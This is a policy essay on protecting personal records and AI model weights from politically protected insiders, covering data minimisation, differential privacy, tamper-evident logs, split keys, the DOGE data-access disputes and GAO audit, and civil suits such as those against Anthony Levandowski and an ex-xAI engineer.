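Limiting transfer speed protects model weights because the files are huge and half a model is worth very little. Personal records are small, and even one can be valuable to a thief. A single tax file can be enough for blackmail or identity theft, and at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy a million 200-byte records in about 33 minutes. Far more people also need personal data for ordinary work. A pensions agency has thousands of staff who look up claimants every day, whereas an AI company can limit direct access to a model's weights to a few dozen people.

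Insider risk is harder to manage in government, where an insider with political protection may also have authority over the safeguards, or a patron who does. The insider can use that authority to order access, waive a rule or fire anyone who objects.

### Holding and exposing less data

Data minimisation, which means collecting only what a task requires and deleting it afterwards, protects against insiders of any rank because they cannot copy records that do not exist. The Privacy Act already limits federal agencies to keeping personal information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order, though a president can widen that purpose with a new order. An AI company can delete users' conversations after a fixed period and strip names from training data before engineers see it. The Social Security Administration can do less of this because it needs people's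 birth dates and earnings for decades.

An organisation can split the data it has to keep. One database holds names and addresses, another holds medical or financial details under a meaningless code, and a small table links the two. This only partly protects people, because the details can identify them without the table. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

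Researchers rarely need to hold the records. In a query-only enclave, they send queries and receive only the answers. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform covering the health records of more than 50 million people, researchers write their programs using made-up patient data. The platform then runs the programs on the real records where they are already stored, and staff check the results before releasing them.

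A benefits officer has to open named people's files, but the system can show one record at a time, cap the daily number and block bulk export. Someone limited to 200 files a day would need 20 working years to copy a million. Database administrators can usually get around such a cap, so large exports should need two-party authorisation.

### Differential privacy

Published statistics can also reveal sensitive data. Suppose an employer reports that 41 staff receive a disability benefit and, after one person leaves, reports 40. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows who left learns something about that person's health.

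Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to results. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accurate results.

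One person can change a count by at most one, so the employer can protect the count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published figure will be off by 2 on average, and seeing it can change the odds in someone's guess about the departed colleague by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.65. Someone who began with an even guess could then become at most 62% sure, even if they knew everyone else's status.

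The protection weakens with each question answered, because the values of ε add up. Ten such counts about the same people have a combined ε of 5, which raises the ceiling from 62% to over 99%. An organisation therefore has to set a total "privacy budget" and stop answering once users exhaust it.

Differential privacy limits what released results reveal, but it does not stop someone with access to the raw records from copying them. Local differential privacy adds random noise to each person's data on their own device, so the organisation never holds the true answers. This works for estimating how many people use an app feature, but not for tasks that need accurate individual records, such as calculating a pension from a birth date.

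### When the insider can change the rules

The people who enforce these limits usually answer to a superior. In early 2025, two security chiefs at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) refused to give DOGE staff access to classified material. Officials told AP that the staff lacked the necessary clearances, so the law obliged the two men to refuse. PBS reported that the administration put both on leave. But a DOGE spokeswoman wrote that nobody had accessed classified material without proper clearance, and the personnel files the team wanted were not themselves classified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Behind DOGE's Standoff at USAID*.

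That month the SSA's acting head, Michelle King, left after refusing DOGE staff access to sensitive information, according to people quoted by Fortune (2025). Her replacement, Leland Dudek, had been on leave for sharing information with DOGE, ProPublica reported.

Technical controls did not fail in either dispute. Once a new official approves an insider's access, the insider is authorised, at least formally, and may not need a pardon.

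### GAO's audit of the Treasury payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes almost 90% of federal payments. A January 2025 executive order required agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) examined how the bureau handled two members of the Treasury's DOGE team, whom it calls employees A and B. Employee B had direct access to three payment systems and could view, copy and print their data.

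GAO checked 14 standard controls. The bureau had fully implemented five, partly implemented seven and failed to implement one. The remaining control, on reviewing system changes, did not apply because the team made no changes.

| Control | What the bureau had to do | What happened | Bureau's response to GAO's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Match checks to the sensitivity of the post | B had preliminary checks and an interim clearance; policy did not specify whether these were enough for broad access | Existing Treasury rules already cover it |
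| Training | Train users in security and privacy | B attended a briefing of which the bureau had no detailed record, and left before completing the training | Agreed |
| Signed security rules | Get a signature before giving access | B never signed; officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had done so | Treasury now has a process, though GAO has seen no proof |
| Correct access level | Give only the access approved | An administrator mistakenly let B's account change data in one system for a day; B did not use it | Agreed |
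| Departure | Remove access, hold an exit interview and get a signature | The bureau removed access the same day, but nobody did the rest | Its procedures do not cover Treasury employees |
| Software, removable drives and disk encryption (three controls) | Block unapproved software, control drives and encrypt laptops | Met | None needed |
| Outgoing data (two controls) | Encrypt sensitive data and stop leaks | The monitoring tool did not block unencrypted data sent to other agencies | Agreed |
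| Activity logs (two controls) | Keep logs and review them | Met | None needed |
| Detecting misuse | Identify unauthorised use | Officials missed an improper email until B had left | Agreed, as part of the recommendation on outgoing data |

The email concerned USAID payments. A asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they had received, then forwarded it to B. On January 30, 2025, B emailed it to two DOGE staff at another agency without the required approval. B had password-protected the file but included the password in the same email. Officials found the email when they examined B's laptop after B resigned on February 6. They considered it low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates.

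B could not yet view data in the payment systems when this happened. The spreadsheet left the bureau's control because a senior adviser asked for it and an employee complied. Tighter limits on B's account would not have prevented that, but a check on outgoing email might have.

B also tried to connect a USB device to the laptop, but the laptop blocked it. Connecting a device did not in itself break the rules. GAO could not examine the device, and neither A nor B had answered its requests for comment.

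The controls that worked were mostly automatic and applied to every laptop. The five controls on granting and removing access relied on someone checking a form or insisting on a step, and none was fully in place. GAO attributed the failures to missing procedures and confusion, and did not report that anyone had ordered staff to waive a rule. Some staff may still have hesitated to object. David Lebryk, a Treasury official with more than 30 years' service, retired when DOGE staff asked for access to sensitive data, according to Fortune (2025).

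The department's own inspector general reached a milder verdict in June. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) found that the bureau had followed its access procedures for 19 of 20 users. The exception had skipped the normal onboarding process, and the dates match GAO's account of B. The high compliance rate is little comfort here, because the exception was the user with unusual political backing. Treasury OIG also warned that without a signed copy of the rules, the bureau might be unable to discipline someone who broke them. The missing form could therefore have prevented discipline, which is one of the penalties a pardon does not remove.

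In September 2026, GAO reported that the bureau had not implemented any of GAO's six recommendations, including the three it had accepted, and that a second audit of the Treasury was under way.

### Logs that an agency cannot rewrite

Employee A never had an account. Bureau staff opened systems and showed A the data, an arrangement officials called "over the shoulder" access. Because the logs did not link this viewing to A, the bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved.

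Good logging would have to record such viewing and survive an attempt to erase the record. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. If the agency sends the latest code to an outside body every hour, officials can no longer rewrite the log unnoticed, and the outside body can ask why if a code fails to arrive. To learn what someone deleted, the outside body also needs an encrypted copy of the entries. An AI company worried about its own chief executive could use an outside auditor in that role.

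One working example is Certificate Transparency, a system in which companies that issue certificates proving a website's identity enter them in public logs. In September 2015, Google found in those logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec dismissed staff over the incident, and after further problems browser makers stopped trusting its certificates.

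The log worked because Google was checking it and browser makers could penalize Symantec without a prosecutor. An outside copy of an agency's log would need someone to check it as closely. It would also miss anything that staff never entered, such as the name of a person reading the screen over their shoulder.

### Keys in separate hands

An organization can divide a key so that, say, any three of seven holders can use it together but two cannot. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, protects the master key of the domain name system in a similar way. Volunteers from several countries hold the keys to boxes of smart cards, and at least three must attend each signing ceremony. The arrangement has worked since 2010, with occasional trouble. In February 2020, for example, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe would not open.

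When a key is split so that every share is required, losing one share can make the data permanently unreadable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such systems, had to repeat an election because one of three trustees had lost his share of the key and all three were needed to count the votes.

The holders also need to answer to different people. Under the Clinton administration's 1993 plan for the Clipper encryption chip, the standards agency NIST and an office of the Treasury would each have held half of every key, and a president could have given orders to both. Giving a share to GAO would avoid that but might be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. A court might be safer, since judges already decide whether to issue search warrants.

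Split keys suit backups, archives and full exports. They are much less useful for a system that has to pay pensions every day, because staff must be able to read the data to do their work. An official who controls the live system could still copy records from it.

### Court orders

Courts can overrule an agency's head. From February 8 to April 11, 2025, a court order barred the Treasury's DOGE team from payment systems. The court then allowed access under conditions. But the order came nine days after B's email.

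A slower case concerned the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM broke two provisions of the Privacy Act by giving DOGE staff access from January 2025. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that 20 people had administrator-level permissions without completing the required privacy training. By the time of the ruling, OPM had withdrawn the access and many of the staff had left government, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), a post from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports the plaintiffs.

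The judge has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want any copies that DOGE staff still have to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government argues that no further relief is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Any copies could have existed for twenty-one months, so an early temporary order is much more useful than a final victory.

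People can also disobey court orders. The Justice Department later acknowledged that DOGE staff at the SSA kept some access after a judge had temporarily blocked it. A judge can punish defiance as criminal contempt, but a president can pardon that too, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff convicted of ignoring a court order. Civil contempt, which uses fines or detention to make someone obey, is a better tool because a pardon generally does not cover it.

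### Inspectors

GAO is harder to silence than an agency's inspector general because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can start the removal process. But GAO depends on agencies for records, and several agencies withheld them during its September 2026 review.

FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) describes agencies' reasons for resisting the audit. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a committee's ranking minority member. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of "an undue burden" on its work. Other agencies cited pending lawsuits. GAO replied that it had ample legal authority and had routinely obtained the same kind of information.

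The Government Accountability Office can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its best-known attempt, against Vice President Dick Cheney, in 2002. Copying the logs to an outside body in advance would avoid much of this problem, because inspectors would not have to request them from the agency they were inspecting.

### Staff who refuse or report

Federal law protects most civilian employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. It also protects those who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. In 2014, that office secured settlements for three employees of the Phoenix veterans' hospital system who had faced retaliation after reporting problems there.

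The protection usually comes only after an employee has lost the job and appealed to a board whose members the president appoints. From January 2017 to March 2022, under presidents of both parties, that board had too few members to decide appeals. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025. An employee asked to hand over a database that week could not have been confident that either body would help.

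A better procedure would pause the access as soon as someone objects and send the objection to someone the requesting official cannot fire. Private employers could do the same. California's SB 53 protects certain staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, but it might not cover reports of an executive copying users' conversations. The state's general whistleblower law would probably be more useful because it covers reports of any suspected legal violation.

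### The case against strict controls

Strict controls delay legitimate work. Some career officials at the SSA welcomed DOGE because they hoped it would modernise the agency. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), one described spending 29 years trying to use data "in ways that the agency would never get around to". Keeping databases apart can also cost money. Treasury OIG learned of more than 13,000 overseas payments, worth over $18 million, to people with unpaid debts on record. The payment system could not check the debtor database. The system lacked this feature, but deliberately separating databases to protect privacy could have the same effect.

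Letting career staff block access to records also raises a democratic objection, because voters elect a president to direct the executive branch and staff could use that power to block policies they dislike. The Supreme Court's decision to let DOGE members use SSA data shows that an official's refusal can have less legal support than it first appears to. But a lawful aim seldom requires access to everything. In the OPM case, Cote found no support in the record for the idea that modernisation had prompted such sweeping access.

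Controls that delay and record an order for access to sensitive data are easier to defend than controls that let an official veto it. An agency could require the order in writing, with a stated purpose, and notify its inspector general and an outside body. Access would begin after three working days unless a court intervened. Elected officials' lawful orders would still be carried out, and anyone harmed would have time to sue. Emergencies would need a faster route, which people would be tempted to overuse, so the outside body should review each use afterwards.

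Monitoring can also be used against whistleblowers. Around 2010, the Food and Drug Administration began secretly monitoring the computers of several of its scientists, who had warned that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The monitoring software captured their messages to members of Congress and to lawyers. The agency said it was investigating leaks of companies' confidential information, and there may have been a real leak. A politically protected manager could use the same tools to find whoever reported a theft. An insider-threat team should therefore need outside approval before it searches a named employee's messages, and should have no access to that employee's communications with inspectors, lawyers or Congress.

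## Civil liability as a substitute for prosecution

When controls fail and prosecutors do nothing, the owner of stolen material can still sue. A pardon does not end civil claims, and a civil court can order someone to hand over devices, stay away from a rival's project or pay damages. The best test of this approach so far is the case of Anthony Levandowski, the Google engineer whom Trump pardoned. A court ordered him to pay $179 million, but another company paid a large part of it.

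### Levandowski's theft and pardon

Levandowski joined Google in 2007, helped found its self-driving car project and led the team that built its laser sensors. He earned about $134 million there in salary and bonuses, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). While still at Google, he secretly set up competing companies, including the self-driving truck business Otto, and in autumn 2015 he began talks with Uber. He resigned on January 27, 2016. That April, Uber agreed to buy Otto and signed an indemnity promising to cover certain claims against him.

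As he prepared to leave, Levandowski downloaded thousands of project files onto his own laptop. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to one, over an internal progress report. He admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that the loss might be as much as $1.5 million. Judge William Alsup, who called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", sentenced him on August 4, 2020 to 18 months in jail, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*).

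Alsup postponed the prison term because of the pandemic, and Levandowski had served none of it when Trump pardoned him in January 2021. His lawyers filed the pardon minutes before he was due to appear in front of Alsup again, according to Bloomberg (2022).

### The $179 million judgment

Google had started its civil case in October 2016, almost three years before the indictment. In arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial, Google accused Levandowski of disloyalty, breach of contract and unfair competition. Engadget's *Ex-Waymo engineer Levandowski ordered to pay Google $179 million* (2020) quotes his lawyer as saying the dispute was "not about trade secrets but about employees leaving Google for new opportunities". Google did not need a criminal conviction to win on those claims, and the pardon gave Levandowski no grounds to challenge the result.

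Google also gathered evidence without the FBI. Its lawyers told Roemer (2020) that the arbitrators had issued and enforced 16 subpoenas, which the lawyers used to get material from Uber and from Levandowski's associates.

In an interim ruling in March 2019, the arbitrators held Levandowski liable for $127 million and jointly liable with his colleague Lior Ron for another $1 million, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Awarded $128m Over Staff Move To Uber*. Interest and legal fees had raised the total to about $179 million by March 4, 2020, when a San Francisco court confirmed the award. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy within hours, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million.

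He then sued Uber to enforce the indemnity, which Uber said did not cover the judgment. The three sides settled in February 2022, four days before the trial was due to start. Waymo, formerly Google's car project, had already settled a separate trade-secret suit against Uber.

| Payment | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trade-secret suit against Uber (2018) | About $245 million in Uber shares | Uber |
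| Google's claim against Ron (2020) | $9.7 million | Uber |
| Google's judgment against Levandowski (2022) | Sealed | Uber |
| The rest of Google's settlement with Levandowski | $25 million to $30 million | Levandowski's assets |
| Contribution to his bankruptcy estate | $2 million | Uber |

The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) describes the sealed sum as a "substantial portion" of the $120 million that Google had clawed back. Even without that sum, Google and Waymo secured about $280 million, though it took more than five years. Levandowski's share was 14% to 17% of the judgment.

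The bankruptcy judge later observed that, because Uber had paid Google directly, Levandowski "retained the benefit of the salary and bonuses he wrongfully obtained". In January 2025 she ruled that Uber's payment counted as his taxable income. She did not calculate the tax he owed, and the amount of the payment is sealed. If it were $100 million, the tax at the top federal and Californian rates would be about $50 million before any deductions.

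For Levandowski, civil liability was a far larger financial threat than prosecution. His criminal fine and restitution together came to less than 0.5% of the civil judgment. But he was exposed to both threats when he took the files, and neither deterred him. The judgment was so large mainly because Google had paid him so much, so his case is also a poor guide to what other engineers would owe.

### Claims a company can bring

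Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let companies bring trade-secret claims in federal court. The company must show that the information was secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Improper acquisition is enough for a claim against the thief, so the company does not have to prove that anyone used the secret. Most states have similar laws.

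| Claim | Main remedies | Main difficulty against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Injunction; the owner's losses and the thief's gains; up to twice that amount again for wilful and malicious theft | The owner must identify the secret and show that it guarded it |
| California trade-secret law | Much the same | The owner must describe the secret before demanding evidence about it |
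| Contract and duty of loyalty | Injunction; losses; sometimes repayment of salary and bonuses | Courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract |
| Federal computer-fraud law | Injunction; losses, normally if they reach $5,000 | After *Van Buren*, misusing valid access is usually not enough |
| California computer-crime law | Injunction; losses; sometimes punitive damages | It exempts acts within the scope of a person's job |

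A civil claimant has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The claimant also doesn't have to show an intent to help a foreign government, the issue on which Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed. Civil liability can therefore be more certain than criminal punishment if the claimant has the evidence.

The federal immunity for whistleblowers applies to these suits, including claims under state trade-secret law, as well as to prosecutions. An employer that does not mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The immunity does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, though a court may refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime.

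### How quickly a court can act

Injunctions can arrive quickly, as in the suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against its former engineer Xuechen Li. The company sued on August 28, 2025, alleging that Li had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. According to the complaint, he had sold about $7 million of company shares three days before he quit and had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025).

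Judge Rita Lin issued a restraining order five days later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices, online accounts and passwords for a forensic search. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Such an order is provisional and does not establish that he stole anything.

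Five days is quick for a court but far too slow if an engineer has already sent a model's weights to a buyer. An injunction is more useful when the thief still has the only stolen copy and plans to use it in a new job.

Criminal proceedings can hinder civil ones. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to his own filings. Judge Lin therefore let him object to handing over devices or answering questions because he might incriminate himself. A pardon would weaken that objection, because people generally cannot refuse to testify about a crime they can no longer be punished for, though state charges could preserve it. A pardon might therefore help an AI company question the thief, but the company would lose whatever evidence an FBI search would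 have produced.

A judge can enforce an injunction through civil contempt, which a pardon generally does not cover. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found that a former employee and his new company had violated a restraining order by leaving AI agents running that had been built with the old employer's information or still had access to it. The judge rejected the former employee's attempt to distinguish the agents' actions from his own conduct, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026).

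### The judgment-proof problem

Damages deter people only up to the amount they can pay, because a court cannot collect more than a person owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

An engineer with $2 million therefore stands to lose $2 million whether the award is $2 million or $179 million. With the 40% chance of discovery used earlier, and assuming the company always wins, the expected loss is $800,000 in both cases. If the engineer could pay in full, the expected loss from the larger award would be $71.6 million.

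The larger award is a slightly greater threat, because creditors can also collect from future wages. Debts for wilful and malicious injury survive bankruptcy, and creditors in California can generally take up to a fifth of a debtor's take-home pay. An engineer who takes home $300,000 a year could lose $60,000 a year, or $600,000 over a decade, which would raise their total exposure from $2 million to $2.6 million.

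Courts can also take the proceeds of the theft if they can find them. For an engineer who sells the weights for $2 million and has another $2 million to lose, the crime then stops being profitable once the chance of discovery reaches 50%, the same threshold as with the alarm that stops a theft in time.

Wealthy defendants can try to put their assets out of reach. Uber alleged that Levandowski had sheltered more than $66 million in entities belonging to family and friends. It also challenged his claim that creditors could not collect from a retirement account worth almost $17.2 million, which had started with $4,326. The bankruptcy judge said she viewed many of his transactions with "an incredibly jaundiced eye", according to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski's tactics to protect wealth from creditors*. The settlement resolved these disputes without an admission. It did recover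 $7 million he had put into a charitable trust, according to the *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* that Keller and Silveira (2022) filed on his behalf.

### Suing the new employer

When a thief cannot pay damages, a company can sue whoever hired the thief. Waymo got far more from Uber than Google could have collected from Levandowski. But Uber maintained that it had never used Waymo's technology, and Fortune (2018) suggested that Waymo's parent company settled mid-trial because it had doubts about its case.

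xAI had less success against OpenAI. In September 2025 it accused its rival of poaching staff to obtain secrets, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code. OpenAI called the suit groundless. It said that it had withdrawn Li's job offer before he started and that Fraiture had deleted any downloads before joining.

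Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". She allowed xAI to amend its complaint but refused a six-month pause to look for more evidence. The amended complaint relied partly on OpenAI's questions to Li about his past projects, which Lin considered a routine part of hiring. On June 15 she dismissed the suit again, without permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. That ended the case in her court unless an appeals court revives it.

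The quick order against Li helped keep him out of OpenAI, which left xAI with no basis for saying that OpenAI had used anything he took. California courts also reject the theory, accepted in some other states, that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A company may therefore have to choose between preventing the damage, which is usually better, and building a claim against someone who can pay for it.

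It is especially hard to prove that a rival used a stolen research secret, because an outsider cannot see which training method produced the rival's model. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for implausibly fast progress. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a court restrained a self-driving start-up that had shown advanced abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. A sudden improvement is weaker evidence against an AI company, because AI companies improve their models so often. Stolen weights should be easier to identify, particularly if they contain a hidden mark.

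None of this helps if the thief sells to a hostile government or founds a company abroad, as Ding did. An American court can rule against a foreign buyer, but the plaintiff may have no way to collect.

### Clawing back pay

Google's approach works even when there is no new employer to sue. AI engineers earn enough that losing past and future pay would matter to them, and the employer may already hold part of that pay as unvested shares.

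In the earlier example, an engineer certain of a pardon would still choose not to steal if being caught cost at least $5 million. An AI company could get close to that figure by paying senior staff partly in shares that they would forfeit for stealing. But an employee who is about to resign will lose unvested shares anyway, so the threat of forfeiture hardly affects the people most likely to take files. The company would need to delay some payments until a year or two after departure, when it has had time to check its logs. Otherwise, once an employee has sold their shares, as Li allegedly did, the company has to go to court to recover the money.

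Employers could abuse such terms to punish people who join a competitor or report misconduct. California law voids most restrictions on working for a competitor and limits the recovery of wages already paid. A narrow clause that applies only after an arbitrator or court finds theft would be easier to defend, though slower to enforce.

### Insurance and liability for weak security

Compulsory insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem for accidents, because the insurer pays what the person at fault cannot. It is a poor fit for theft, because California does not allow insurers to cover a person's wilful wrongdoing, and a thief with full cover would have even less to fear. The AI company could insure itself, but standard policies against employee theft often exclude trade secrets. An insurer that did offer cover might require two-party authorisation or egress limits, and these controls would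 do more good than the payout.

Lawmakers could instead hold the company liable for poor security, since it controls the safeguards and has more money than any employee. California already lets consumers sue without proving a loss when a failure to take reasonable security measures causes certain breaches of personal data. Damages originally ranged from $100 to $750 per person, so a breach affecting a million users could cost at least $100 million. People harmed by stolen model weights have no similar fixed sum to claim, and would have to prove that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused their injury.

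Like the penalties in California's SB 53, such liability works regardless of what federal prosecutors do, but it has two weaknesses. A company that must pay for each theft it discovers may look less hard for thefts, so the rules also need penalties for concealment. And damage from a dangerous model could exceed even a large developer's wealth, which would make the company itself judgment-proof.

### Claims by people in government records

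People whose government records are copied have weaker claims than AI companies do. The Privacy Act lets them sue the agency but not the official who took the data. To win money they must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that they suffered "actual damages".

Supreme Court decisions have made the requirement to prove actual damages hard to meet. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had disclosed a miner's Social Security number. The Court held that he could not collect the statutory minimum of $1,000 without proving some actual damage. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Social Security Administration had told another agency about a pilot's HIV status. The Court held that "actual damages" did not include his emotional distress. Most people whose records leave an agency will have no financial loss to show, at least until a criminal uses the data.

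Claims against the official personally face other obstacles. If the Justice Department certifies that a federal employee was acting within the scope of the job, the government normally replaces the employee as defendant in a suit for negligence or another civil wrong, though a court can review the certification. The Supreme Court has also become very reluctant to allow suits against officials for violating the Constitution. An employee who took records to a private employer would have trouble claiming that this was part of the job, but may be unable to compensate the people affected. A thief with $2 million who had copied records on 500 million people could pay each of them less than half a cent.

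Federal law protects tax records better, setting damages of at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. The government pays if a federal employee was responsible, and otherwise the offender pays.

To sue, people must first establish standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over the false flags. By analogy, a person whose file an insider copied but never passed on may lack standing.

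Government agencies have paid after some data losses. In 2006, burglars stole a laptop and drive holding data on 26.5 million veterans from the home of a Department of Veterans Affairs employee. The department settled for $20 million, about 75 cents per person. After foreign hackers took records on some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million to people who could show losses. The people who took the data did not contribute to either settlement.

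### The suits over DOGE's access

The main suits over DOGE have asked judges to stop access to data or order its deletion, because damages are hard to win. Results have varied by court and agency.

| Records | Early result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury payment systems (suit by states) | Access blocked in February 2025 | The judge allowed access under conditions from April |
| Social Security | Access restricted in March 2025 | The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025 |
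| Education, OPM and Treasury (suit in Maryland) | Access blocked in February and March 2025 | An appeals court threw out the injunction in August 2025 |
| Student records at the Education Department (suit in Washington) | Judge refused to block access in February 2025 | No early protection for the students |
| OPM (suit in New York) | Access restricted in June 2025 | The judge found Privacy Act violations in October 2026; remedy undecided |

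Much of the disagreement concerned standing. Some judges compared DOGE's access to a stranger looking through private papers, which courts have long treated as an injury in itself. Others saw government employees reading government files, and doubted that anyone had been harmed without a further disclosure. The second view leaves the people in the files without a practical remedy when an insider secretly keeps a copy, because they will not know about the disclosure that would let them sue.

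The New York ruling shows that plaintiffs can win without proving that data leaked. But an order against an agency does not deter an individual much, since the agency bears the legal costs.

### Who can release a claim or pay it

A presidential pardon cannot cancel a private company's civil claim, but the company can give the claim up. A developer that relies on government contracts or export licences might decide not to sue an insider with powerful friends. Its motive would be hard to detect, because companies often drop claims that are weak.

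Someone else can also pay on the thief's behalf, as Uber did for Ron and partly for Levandowski. California law voids an agreement to cover a future act if the person knows the act is unlawful when doing it, and an agreement to cover a past act if the act was a felony. Levandowski and Uber settled before a trial could test how such rules applied to him. These rules do not prevent a wealthy supporter from giving a thief the money after a judgment.

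Besides certifying that an employee acted within the scope of the job, the Justice Department can protect government staff by paying for a lawyer, and it may agree to cover a judgment if it considers this to be in the government's interest. An administration can also settle claims against its agencies on terms that impose nothing on individual officials.

Congress can go further and end private claims by statute. In 2008 it protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks, and courts then dismissed dozens of pending cases. Such a law needs a majority in both houses, so an insider has much less reason to count on one than on a pardon.
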